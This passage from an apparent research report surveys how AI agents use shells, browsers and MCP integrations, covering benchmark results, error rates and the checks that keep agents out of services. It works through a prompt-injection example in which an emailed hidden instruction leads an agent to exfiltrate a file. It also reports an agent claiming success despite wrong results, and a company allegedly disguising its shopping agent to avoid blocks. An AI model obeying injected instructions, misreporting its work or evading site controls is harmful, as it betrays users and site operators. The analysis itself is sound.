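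The 45.4% figure is still not a reliable estimate of how often agents use general-purpose tools. But it is more than three times 14.3%, and only severe errors, mostly in the same direction, would remove that gap. The nine-point rise in monthly downloads is less robust, because a change in the popularity of a few servers could produce most of it.

### Tools that never appear in a register

Neither Stein's count nor the download figures include the shells built into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar products. A developer who runs Claude Code without an MCP server has no integrations by either measure, no matter which systems the agent can reach through its shell.

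The omission also affects counts of particular abilities. To show how regulators might use the data, Stein tracked servers that can make payments, which rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Claude graded each server from 0 to 4, where 0 means no payment functions and 4 means the server can make a payment directly, for example in cryptocurrency. Its instructions give Desktop Commander as an example of a 0, which fits the program's purpose, but an agent with Desktop Commander and a key to a payment service could write a short script to send money. The number of payment servers shows how much interest developers have in agent payments, but a firm can't conclude from it that agents without a payment server are unable to pay anyone.

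Agents can also write new tools during a task, as Claude did when Zechner wanted to read his browser's login cookies. Nobody has to publish such a tool, and the agent can delete it afterwards. Stein found evidence of AI assistance in 6% of the servers that developers created in January 2025 and in 62% of those from February 2026. Stein looked for traces such as a coding agent's name in the project's history, so these figures exclude AI help that left no trace. Stein expects that developers can publish more tools with AI assistance because each takes less work, but also that they may publish fewer if agents can make reliable tools whenever they need them.

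Stein warns that the monitoring method "will cease to be useful" if agents start building their tools as needed. Stein also expects tool counts to become less and less informative about particular sectors if general-purpose tools keep spreading. A regulator can learn something about agents in medicine from a new server for editing medical images, but another million downloads of a browser tool could reflect anything from software testing to buying train tickets. Stein suggests watching published skills as well, since these describe specific tasks.

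### One entry for thousands of services, and many entries for one

Some integrations connect agents to many more services than a count of integrations would suggest. Zapier, a company that links web applications to one another, had a catalogue of 30,000 tools across 7,000 services in 2025, according to Microsoft. A count of servers could record that whole catalogue as one entry. An agent connected to Zapier still needs the user's permission for each service, so it might be able to reach only a few of them or several hundred.

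Cloudflare's Code Mode makes the number of tools equally uninformative. A conventional MCP server for a large API offers a separate tool for each thing the API can do. With Code Mode, the model can cover the whole API with two tools, one to search the API's functions and another to run code that calls them. Replacing a long list of tools with this pair would sharply reduce the count, while the agent's reach would stay the same or grow. Ronacher's server is more extreme, with a single tool for running Python.

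The total also depends on whether a researcher counts pieces of software or the places where they run. Microsoft notes that Shopify has enabled MCP for millions of online shops, which could count as one integration or as millions. Both methods are defensible. Counting each shop comes closer to measuring reach, because each is a separate business that an agent could buy from, but the total would then mostly reflect the size of Shopify.

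Duplicates push the total up. Microsoft found 32 servers with a tool named exactly "search", and more than 20 differently named tools for searching the web. Some of these search different things, but an agent with one good web search gains little reach from a second. It also gains little from another way into a system it can already use, as with Google Drive. Microsoft's agent system, Magentic-One, can use GitHub through a browser or by typing git commands. Adding GitHub's MCP server extends its reach only if the server has a login that the browser and terminal lack, which can happen because the agent signs in to each separately.

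Other entries may not work. Microsoft's researchers sampled servers from Smithery and another registry and tried to start each one. They discarded those that were empty, failed to start or had the same features as another, which left 1,470. A program then called the tools with inputs written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Of 5,983 results that the servers had not marked as errors, the model classified 3,536 as containing an error message. These results don't show that most published tools are broken, because many popular servers need a login that the researchers didn't have, and some of the test inputs were probably wrong.

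### Occupations with no tools

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, lists 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, collected from seven public directories as of May 2026 with duplicates removed. That is more than six times as many servers as Stein found three months earlier. Growth probably explains some of the difference, but so do the rules for inclusion. Stein required a README that clearly described the tools and, for projects found on GitHub, at least one star.

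Cohere studied what work people are building agents to automate. Its researchers matched each tool to the closest task description in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task. Tools that only inform a person or handle one step of a larger process did not qualify. Only 2.6% of the tools qualified. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no tools, and Cohere concludes that for a great many jobs "no one is building anything yet".

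For physical work, this conclusion is reasonable. Stein, who also matched tools to occupations, found that almost all the occupations without any tools were ones that people don't do on a computer. An agent can't repair a roof through a browser, so the lack of roofing tools reflects a real limit.

The reasoning is much weaker for work that people do on screens. The tools that passed Cohere's test match 1,380 task descriptions, about 15% of the tasks that software could perform. The remaining 85% have no matching tool, but an agent with a browser or a shell may still be able to do some of them. Cohere's method compares each tool with the single closest task, so a browser tool can match at most one task description, however many kinds of work people use it for. The method would therefore probably miss the agent that changes the boat company's bookings on a web page, or the one that Ivanov and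 colleagues ran in Odoo.

Counts of tools per task have a similar problem. More than a thousand of the tools that Cohere matched to graphic designers fall under one task description, "Use computer software to generate new images." The thousandth image generator adds very little to what agents can do for a designer, and much less than the first tool for a neglected task could.

Cohere's approach has some merit, because a dedicated tool shows that a developer judged a task suitable for automation and built something for it, while a browser that can open a form shows only that an agent might be able to fill it in. Across 178 occupations, Cohere's results had a correlation of 0.54 with existing estimates of how much language models could speed up the work, so developers seem to build more tools where automation looks feasible. A lack of tools for a job is therefore some evidence that developers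 have little interest in it or expect automation to be difficult, but it isn't evidence that agents can't reach the systems people use in that job.

Cohere says its data show which tools exist, not whether anyone uses them. It also notes that companies build private servers for their own systems, probably often for the back-office work that O\*NET describes, so it treats 2.6% as a minimum. Adding private tools could only raise the number of qualifying tools, assuming the language model's matches are right. But the percentage could fall if most of the private tools handle single steps instead of whole tasks.

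### What agents call in practice

Session logs record every tool call an agent makes, so researchers who have them don't need to estimate use from downloads. Most of the public logs come from software development. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their records. The sessions contain 1,996,558 tool calls by Claude Code, Codex and several other coding agents. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the calls, and built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files another 31%. Tools from user-installed MCP servers account for 1.4%, and built-in web search and page fetching for 0.3%.

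The 45% does not measure how often agents act on outside systems, because most of the shell commands work with files or with git, the program that tracks changes to code, and many of these never leave the developer's computer. A more useful comparison is between MCP tools and shell commands whose purpose is to use a network, such as `curl`, which sends web requests, and `ssh`, which opens a session on another machine. Agents ran this handful of old command-line programs 31,556 times, slightly more than the 27,327 calls they made to all the MCP integrations users had added.

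Neither figure is exact. Some of the network commands probably contacted a test server on the same computer. But commands such as GitHub's `gh` and Google Cloud's `gcloud` also contact outside services, and Baumann and colleagues place them in other categories. The MCP calls may include browser tools such as Playwright's, so even 1.4% could overstate the use of integrations for particular systems. The sample is also unusual, because it covers early users of a new logging program who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the program.

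A much larger set of logs shows a similar pattern. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collects 28.5 million tool calls from GitHub's cloud agents, nearly all by its Copilot agent. GitHub displays the logs for public projects, so developers didn't have to volunteer them, and the data includes failed sessions. File operations account for 39.9% of the calls, the shell for 37.4%, and setting up and reporting progress for 14.2%. Operations on GitHub itself, such as reading issues and posting comments, make up 3.8%. Browser use is part of a remainder of less than 3% that also includes planning, memory and handing work to other agents. Each session runs in a fresh sandbox, without a browser that a person has already logged in to, so the low figure for browser use may not hold for agents on people's own computers.

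*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 432,510 tool calls on the machines of 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex in their daily work. Running commands was the most common action with both products. Although the researchers saw 54 tools in Claude Code and 31 in Codex, three built-in tools accounted for more than 80% of the calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex. Timing figures on SyFI's *TraceLab* website imply roughly 7,500 calls for web and remote lookups, less than 2% of the total.

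Companies hold far more of this evidence than they publish. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users in June 2026, but they reported only totals and did not release the logs, as Richards and colleagues point out.

The logs come from developers, and coding also favours the shell, so these proportions may not apply to other work, such as handling invoices. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that commands and file operations dominated the programming tasks in its benchmark runs. Agents searched the web and fetched pages far more on GAIA, a set of questions that often require looking things up.

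The closest evidence on office work comes from a safety test, *APEX-Harm* (2026), which put Google's Gemini 3.8 under attack in a simulated workplace in 180 runs. The model had separate servers for files, spreadsheets, documents, PDFs, chat, mail and calendars, and another for running code. Of its 8,700 calls, 87.6% went to the code server, while 260 went to the spreadsheet server, 66 to the mail server and 9 to the calendar server. The recorded calls show that the model was writing Python to search the workspace's files and inspect its spreadsheets instead of using the dedicated tools. A single script can perform many operations, so the share of calls probably understates how much of the work went through code.

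This was a test of one model in one artificial setting, so it is weak evidence of how workers' own agents behave. Call frequency is also a poor measure of importance, since a single email to a customer can matter more than hundreds of file searches. Still, the runs show that a model may write code instead of using dedicated tools that could do the same job. Code execution in this workplace also went through an MCP server, so a company that recorded only whether each call used MCP would have counted all 8,700 calls, including code execution, as integration use.

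## Do general-purpose tools work as well as dedicated ones?

Logs such as those from *APEX-Harm* show which tools a model chose, but not whether other tools would have worked better. Several research groups have tested this by giving agents the same tasks with different tools. Their results vary widely, mostly because some dedicated tools cover far more of a program's features than others.

### Business software through MCP tools, a browser and a terminal

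*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested four models on 729 tasks, written or adapted for the study, in three business programs: ServiceNow, which companies use for IT support; GitLab, for software projects; and ERPNext, for sales, stock and accounts. The models attempted the tasks with three sets of tools: the dedicated tools of a public MCP server for that program, a browser, and a terminal from which the agent could send requests to the program's API. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average cost of running the model on one task.

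| Model | Dedicated MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Agents with a browser or a terminal completed about twice as many tasks as agents with dedicated tools. For three of the four models, the browser and the terminal scored within about a point of each other. But the browser cost between two and eight times as much, because the model had to process long page descriptions and screenshots at every step.

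The dedicated tools did badly mainly because they lacked functions the tasks required. In one task, the agent had to order an iPad through ServiceNow. With the MCP tools, it found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead. With a terminal, the agent made several mistakes, including sending requests to addresses that didn't exist, but it corrected them and placed the order.

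Offering more tools didn't solve this problem. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, and agents using it completed 11.5% to 18.5% of the ServiceNow tasks. The ERPNext server had only seven, but these could create, read, change or delete any type of record, and agents with dedicated tools came closest to matching the other agents there. In a further test, Bechard and colleagues replaced the dedicated tools with a single tool that could send any request to the API, which closed nearly the whole gap. A company could offer such a tool through MCP, so the results are evidence against narrow tools, not against MCP itself.

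The researchers used the MCP servers as they found them, and a more complete server would probably score higher. But even on tasks that all three sets of tools could handle, the dedicated tools did worse, because they didn't let the agent fill in certain fields or search in certain ways. The researchers work for ServiceNow, but dedicated tools also came last on the two programs their company doesn't make. A larger limitation is that most tasks were simple, needing only a handful of API requests in a single program.

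The browser was clearly better for a few jobs. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. With a terminal, the agent sent what looked like the right request and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the setting depends on browser cookies that none of the agents copied. The browser was also better for creating workflows that people build by dragging boxes on a screen, because ServiceNow's public API offers no way to create them.

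An agent with both tools could in principle use whichever suits the task. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks only with the terminal and 51 only with the browser, so choosing the right tool every time would have solved 89.1% of tasks, compared with about 73% for either tool alone. When it had both, it scored 72.1%. It used the browser for 82% of its calls and sometimes clicked 30 to 50 times to filter a list, when a few API requests would have been enough. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.0% on ServiceNow with both tools, the highest of any setup.

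Letting agents keep notes also helped. When Sonnet 4.6 saved working procedures in a folder while doing the ServiceNow tasks with a terminal, its average cost per task fell by 43.7% and its success rate rose by 3.4 points. The notes made little difference on GitLab, whose API the model could already use well.

### Adding dedicated tools to a browser

Early studies found that agents did better with code and APIs than with clicking alone. Ivanov and colleagues cite CodeAct, a 2024 agent that acted by running Python scripts and had a 20% higher success rate than agents that called tools through structured text. Another 2024 study was the first to compare APIs and browsing on WebArena, a test built on working copies of a shop, a forum, GitLab and other websites. According to Bechard and colleagues, it found that agents with APIs beat agents that only browsed, and agents with both did best.

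Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, repeated the WebArena comparison with five models. The dedicated tools came from a library of more than 2,000 API functions that people had written for these websites. All five models completed more tasks when they could use the library as well as the browser. GPT-5's success rate rose from 36.5% to 49.9%, and that of the smaller GPT-5-mini rose from 19.3% to 38.9%.

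The two studies used very different dedicated tools, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those from ServiceNow. The WebArena library averaged 437 functions per website, and agents used at least one of them on 89% of tasks. The agents could also use the browser when a function was missing. In both studies, agents did well when they could use most of a program's features, whether through a large library, a browser or unrestricted use of the API.

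Model-written tools were much less useful. When GPT-5-mini wrote the tools, GPT-5's score on WebArena fell from 52.9% to 50.9%, while the weaker GPT-5-nano's rose from 24.4% to 28.6%. Lou and colleagues conclude that such tools help reliably only when the model writing them is clearly stronger than the model using them. Many of the tools from another system, SkillWeaver, packed a long series of clicks into one function and were so specific that no agent called them. GPT-5 did better when the researchers rewrote the SkillWeaver tools as plain instructions, which it could follow in part or ignore.

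Agents also generally used more tokens once they had dedicated tools. With the large library, they needed more steps per task too, because they had to search for a suitable function and read how it worked.

The browser software mattered as much as the tools. In the test of model-written tools, GPT-5 completed 52.9% of tasks with a browser alone, compared with 49.9% in the other setup, which had a browser and the whole API library. The two setups used slightly different tasks, so the three-point difference means little. One setup gave the model screenshots and the other only text. When the researchers added screenshots to the text-only setup, its scores rose. An agent with a poor browser tool may therefore gain from integrations it wouldn't need with a better one.

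### Controlling the screen compared with dedicated commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen control, the general-purpose tool for desktop software, with sets of commands that developers had built for each program so that agents could operate it without the screen. The 440 tasks covered 18 programs, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet and a 3D design program. Agents using the commands could not write their own code or edit files directly, so they had a dedicated interface rather than an ordinary shell.

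The best agent using the screen, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best agent using the dedicated commands, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%, although it was the newer model. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% when it used the commands.

The commands failed for much the same reason as the MCP tools for ServiceNow. By the researchers' count, the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the tests checked. In a sample of 80 failures, 93.8% came from missing or faulty commands. When the researchers repaired the commands, GPT-5.5's score rose to 69.3%, above the best result with the screen. They used the tests' checks to decide what to repair, so they treat 69.3% as an upper limit rather than a result to expect from ordinary software.

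Agents that used the screen failed for other reasons. Of another 80 failures, 61.3% came from carrying out a procedure wrongly, for example by doing steps out of order or stopping too soon, and the rest came from failing to find the right menu or button. Written step-by-step instructions raised the success rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, but they cut the average time from 397 to 315 seconds.

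Two tasks show what each method does well. The first was to draw a four-page diagram of a computer system, with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. Every agent with dedicated commands succeeded, because each shape took one command. Every agent that used the screen failed. In the runs the researchers examined, these agents ran out of allowed steps with only part of the diagram drawn. The second task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. The results were reversed, because the audio editor's menus offered the function more completely than the commands did.

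Agents are consistently faster with commands than with the screen. GPT-5.4 took an average of 456 seconds per task with the screen, while GPT-5.5 took 188 seconds with the dedicated commands. *OpenComputer* (2026) found the same trade-off on 343 tasks that suit both methods. GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% of them through the screen and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0%. Claude Code completed fewer from a command line but was much faster. Zhou and colleagues drew their tasks from the same collection, so the two studies are not independent.

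On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports a large advantage for the command line. Three agents that had only bash beat three that used the screen, and they needed about half as many steps. The researchers chose the 45 tasks to favour the command line, so the result is weak evidence about phone use in general. The agents using the screen did worst on tasks that involved several apps. None completed more than about 11% of these, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of keeping track of several apps from one screenshot at a time.

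### The same functions in a different format

Many of these comparisons change both the interface and what the agent can do, because an agent with a terminal can do more than one with a few narrow tools. A fair test of MCP against the command line has to offer the same functions both ways. Zechner ran such a test in August 2025 with a program he wrote to control other terminal programs. Claude Code used it as an MCP server and as a command-line program, ten times each on three tasks. Both versions succeeded every time. The MCP version took 51 minutes in total and cost $19.45, against 66 minutes and $19.95 for the command-line version. Part of the difference arose because Claude Code ran a security check on every shell command but not on MCP calls.

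In October 2026, Shi, Pang and Li ran a larger test, *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, with six models in three simulated settings: a household, a shop and a set of science experiments. Neither the command-line format nor the MCP format was consistently better. With Qwen3-14B, the command-line format scored 56.7% on household tasks and the MCP format only 20.1%, but in the shop the MCP format led by 64.4 to 59.5. Which format was cheaper also depended on the setting. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, the two formats were never more than four points apart. Most of the models were small, so differences as large as those for Qwen3-14B may not occur with the models that companies now use for agents.

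The harness around the model can matter more than whether the agent uses MCP or the command line. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared the two across seven harnesses and five models on one software task. The cost ratio between MCP and the command line ranged from 0.43 to 29.06, too inconsistent to show that either was cheaper. However, 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs went to work that the agent never completed, compared with 2.2% for the command line. The task used a service with a mature command-line program, so the result doesn't extend to services without one.

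That study also found that agents often don't use the tools they are supposed to. Only six of 21 runs relied exclusively on the MCP tools the researchers had attached. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested the same choice on a desktop by adding MCP tools to 369 tasks from OSWorld, an established test of computer use. According to *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), even strong models called the tools on only 36.3% of those tasks. It also cites work in which adding MCP tools made a screen-based agent perform worse. Installing an integration therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will use it or perform better with it.

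### Work that takes a person an hour or more

Most of these tasks are short. In the original OSWorld, a typical task takes a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a corrected version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guide, collecting receipts from an email account and a bank's website, and finding an employee number in an old report. It must also notice a new email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim.

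The best agent in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest thinking level, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task, while GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or just under $200 per completed task. GPT-5.5 and the older Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take longer than 163 minutes.

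These agents could use more than the mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, and Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of doing long tasks with general-purpose tools, not just trouble with clicking. The researchers found that the agents did individual actions well but lost track of stated requirements, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check the result.

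In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on this benchmark for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. This looks like more than a threefold improvement on 20.6%, but it counts partial success. Each task has about 27 checks on average, and an agent that passes some of them receives a fraction of the credit. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the two ways of adding up the results:

partial score = the average credit over all tasks

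full completion = the share of tasks with full credit

An agent that earns credits of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on four tasks has a partial score of 70% but has fully completed only 25% of them. The June figure comparable to Astra's partial score of 72.6% is Opus 4.8's 54.8%. The difference still suggests substantial progress if both used the same tasks, but versions of the benchmark differ, and *RSIAgent* used a subset of 82 tasks from a later release. Astra's score also doesn't show how many tasks it finished, because a partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 72.6%.

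Models can rank differently on full completion and partial score. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reported that its largest model fully completed 21.2% of the tasks, slightly more than Opus 4.8, but its partial score of 53.3% was lower than Opus 4.8's. The Qwen-CUA model averaged 207 steps per task.

### How small errors add up

An agent can perform nearly every action correctly and still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ. With 98% success per step, an agent would complete a 50-step task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

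| Success per step | 8 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

Moving a booking on the boat company's web page takes about eight actions, so an agent that gets 98% of them right would succeed about 85% of the time. An agent has fewer chances to go wrong with the `bookings` program or a dedicated tool that moves a booking in one call. This advantage of dedicated tools fits the result for the four-page diagram, where the agent used up its steps drawing each shape by hand. A script gives the same advantage without an integration.

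Neither assumption in the calculation holds exactly. Agents correct some of their errors. An agent that immediately fixes half of its mistakes moves from the first row of the table to the second, which raises its success rate over 50 steps from 36% to 61%. In the ServiceNow tests, API errors were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones, so the agents evidently recovered from most of them.

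Other mistakes produce no error message. Ivanov and colleagues told their agent to order only from American suppliers. Odoo records each supplier's country, but the agent wrote a script that looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the company names. The script ran without an error and chose the wrong suppliers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy tasks and much lower on the hardest tasks, but it almost always reported success. Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* seldom looked for this kind of mistake, spending less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

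Errors are often not independent, as the supplier example also shows. An agent that misunderstands the rule can get every later order wrong, while one that understands it may get them all right. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how fast small errors add up than for predicting a particular agent's score.

Dedicated tools do little to prevent misunderstandings. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models access to 5,571 dedicated MCP tools for 204 applications and set them long tasks with many conditions. The models planned well but often failed to carry out the plan, more often because they broke the task's conditions than because they called a tool incorrectly. An agent with a dedicated purchasing tool can still buy from the wrong supplier, unless the tool's developer built in the company's rules.

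### Why an unreliable agent can still do damage

Low reliability limits useful work more than harm, because useful work often requires every step to be right, while a single wrong action can do damage. If a storm closes the harbour, the boat company needs the agent to move all 40 bookings to the correct day. If the agent moves 39 and cancels the last, one customer has no boat, and the owner may not find out until that customer arrives.

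The difference is greater when someone directs the agent to do harm. Suppose an agent gets only 80% of its actions right. Its chance of completing a 50-step task without an error is about 1 in 70,000, so nobody would use it for such work. But suppose an attacker emails it a hidden instruction to find a file and send it to a stranger. If this takes three actions, the agent succeeds about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the attacker can send the email again, to the same agent or to a thousand others.

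This argument doesn't cover every kind of harm. Errors accumulate in an attack that requires hundreds of correct actions, just as they do in useful work, so the attack becomes less likely to succeed, and each failed attempt gives the victim a chance to notice. Greater reliability makes accidental damage rarer, but it also makes an agent more effective for anyone who wants to misuse it.

It is less clear how often ordinary mistakes cause damage, because most benchmarks check only whether the agent achieved what the user wanted. Bechard and colleagues examined every request that changed something in their test systems and found that unintended changes were rare with both the browser and the terminal, although their tasks were short. *OSWorld 2.0* includes separate checks for harmful side effects in some of its longer tasks, and these showed that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could make good progress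 on a task while doing little to protect the user.

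## What keeps agents out of systems that people can use?

In most of these tests, nothing blocked the agent, because the researchers ran their own copies of the software and gave the agent a login. Live services check who is using them, and some of their operators object to agents altogether, so an agent can't always get into a system that a person can use.

An agent is most likely to succeed when a person has already logged in and lets it work in that session, because services check identity mainly at login. It is least likely to succeed when it must open an account, log in or approve a payment by itself. If the owner of the boat company asks an agent to pay a repair yard £600 through the company's bank, how far the agent gets depends on what the bank checks and when.

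### Passwords, second factors and passkeys

A password tests whether the visitor knows a secret. An agent can type in a password as well as a person can, so a password stops only agents that haven't been given it.

A second factor usually checks whether the visitor also has a particular phone. A bank might text the customer a code or ask them to tap "approve" in an app. An agent working in the office browser can't see the customer's phone, so it has to wait for the customer to respond. The protection is weaker if the code goes somewhere the agent can already read, such as the office email account.

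If the owner logged in that morning, the agent can use the open session without another login code. The bank may still ask for a second factor before a payment. Payment rules in the EU and the UK generally require one for online payments, with exceptions for small amounts and for payees the customer has marked as trusted. If the bank asks for a second factor, the agent could still fill in the yard's account number and the amount, but the owner would have to approve the payment before it went through.

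A passkey replaces a bank password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner's device keeps the private key, and the bank has the public key. At login, the bank sends a random number. The owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The bank then checks the signature with the public key. This tests whether the visitor has the device and can unlock it. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices, and others stay on the device that created them.

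The agent never receives a secret that it could type in elsewhere. If it controls the office computer, it can click the login button, but the device then requires the owner's fingerprint. But after login, the bank's website normally relies on a session cookie, as it does after a password login, and the agent can act in that session. Some services also tie the session to the device, so the cookie won't work on another machine. That hinders an agent running on its developer's servers but not one running in the owner's browser.

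### Identity documents, bodies and voices

Before opening an account, a bank usually asks for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, then a live picture or video of the applicant's face to check that the two match. An agent can fill in the form and upload the photograph, but the applicant has to face the camera. Banks seldom repeat the check later unless something unusual happens, such as a very large transfer or a login from a new phone. An agent can therefore use an existing account much more easily than it can open a new one.

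Other steps require a person to do something physical, such as signing a paper form in front of a witness, putting a card into a reader or collecting a key from a counter. An agent can't do these even with an open session, though it can prepare the form or book the appointment.

Phone calls used to be a similar barrier. Models can now hold spoken conversations, so an agent that has a phone tool can call the repair yard and ask for a copy of the invoice. The bank's phone line is harder to use because staff try to verify that the caller is the customer.

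### CAPTCHAs and background checks

A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor is human. Older CAPTCHAs set a puzzle, such as picking out all the pictures that contain a bus. Puzzles annoy customers and drive some away, so many sites now use checks that run in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which is widely used, scores each session from 0 to 1 based on the browser and the visitor's behavior. A website can refuse visitors who score below a threshold (0.5 by default) or ask them for further proof.

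Bot checks can interrupt an agent even in a session its user has opened, because sites often place them on particular pages, such as a checkout. The user can solve a puzzle for the agent, but a check that runs in the background may give the user nothing to solve, and the site may refuse the request.

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, searched the landing pages of 350,174 heavily visited websites for four common services that try to detect automated visitors. They found at least one on 35,786 sites, about 10%, and two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The true share is probably higher, since many sites use the checks only on inner pages. When the researchers tested the four services on their own websites, none reliably kept automated visitors out.

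### How often live websites block automated browsers

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) provide the best recent measurement of actual blocking in *Detecting Bot Detection*. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, they sent automated browsers to the front pages of the 10,000 highest-ranked websites in a standard popularity ranking. They used Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is based on, each with and without a visible window. They counted a site as blocking a browser if it returned one of three error codes that usually indicate a refusal.

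| Browser | Sites that blocked it | Share of all 10,000 sites | Share of sites that either loaded or blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, no window | 1,521 | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chromium, visible window | 721 | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Firefox, no window | 678 | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, visible window | 677 | 6.8% | 9.5% |

The last column, calculated from the same results, leaves out visits that failed for other reasons, such as a dead address.

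Chromium without a window did worst mainly because it labels itself as automated in every request. Gundelach and colleagues revisited the sites that had refused only this version. Of the 784 that responded, 590 had refused it because of the label alone. This is fairly direct evidence that many sites treat a browser worse when it declares itself automated.

Blocking also depended heavily on the company that delivers a site's pages. Among sites behind Cloudflare, which turns on bot detection by default for its free plans, 37% blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 5% of sites hosted by Google. Some owners may therefore be blocking agents without having decided to. Others could easily block more than they do, since 46% of the 7,944 sites that loaded at least once checked for traces that only automated browsers leave.

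These figures come from browsers that followed a fixed script, with no language model involved, so they are not failure rates for AI agents. The browsers never logged in or went beyond the front page. They connected from a data centre in Germany, and websites tend to trust data centres less than home connections. About 18% of the sites that blocked a browser may have done so for reasons unrelated to automation, such as the visitor's country. An agent in a user's own browser at home would probably meet fewer blocks on front pages, but it might meet more checks when it tries to log in or pay.

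Much of the other evidence concerns crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or for training models. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites data from Cloudflare, which began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Between then and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. A site that blocks crawlers might still allow an agent that is buying something for a customer. But restrictions aimed at agents are also appearing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network's default for newly added sites is now to block bots it classifies as agents from pages that carry advertising.

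There is very little direct evidence of how shops treat an AI agent that openly names itself and its operator. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, earlier studies measured sites' declared policies, whether crawlers obey them, or whether sites can detect agents. The paper proposes a benchmark that compares declared agents with the user's ordinary browser.

### Agents that sign their requests

A declared agent usually identifies itself through its user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that names the software sending it. Any program can put any name there. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced which programs collect web pages for AI chatbots. Some used names their companies had made public, and others used generic ones. A site that relies on these names will therefore miss some AI visitors and may admit an impostor that uses a trusted company's name.

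Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare helped to develop, replaces the name with a signature. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its website. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign certain details, including the site it is contacting and when the signature expires, and includes the public key's location in the request. The site, or a network such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. OpenAI adopted the scheme early for its ChatGPT agent.

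A valid signature shows which company's agent sent the request. It doesn't identify the user or show that the user agreed to the purchase. It also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent would sign its requests as usual. The site still has to decide whether to let the agent in.

Signatures also help sites admit agents much more than they help sites exclude them. An agent that doesn't sign looks like any other unsigned visitor, including almost all humans, so a site needs the same detection methods as before to keep it out. Developers will therefore sign if sites treat signed agents better, for example by sparing them CAPTCHAs, but they have good reason not to if sites use signatures mainly to turn agents away.

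### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (31 October 2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it stop.

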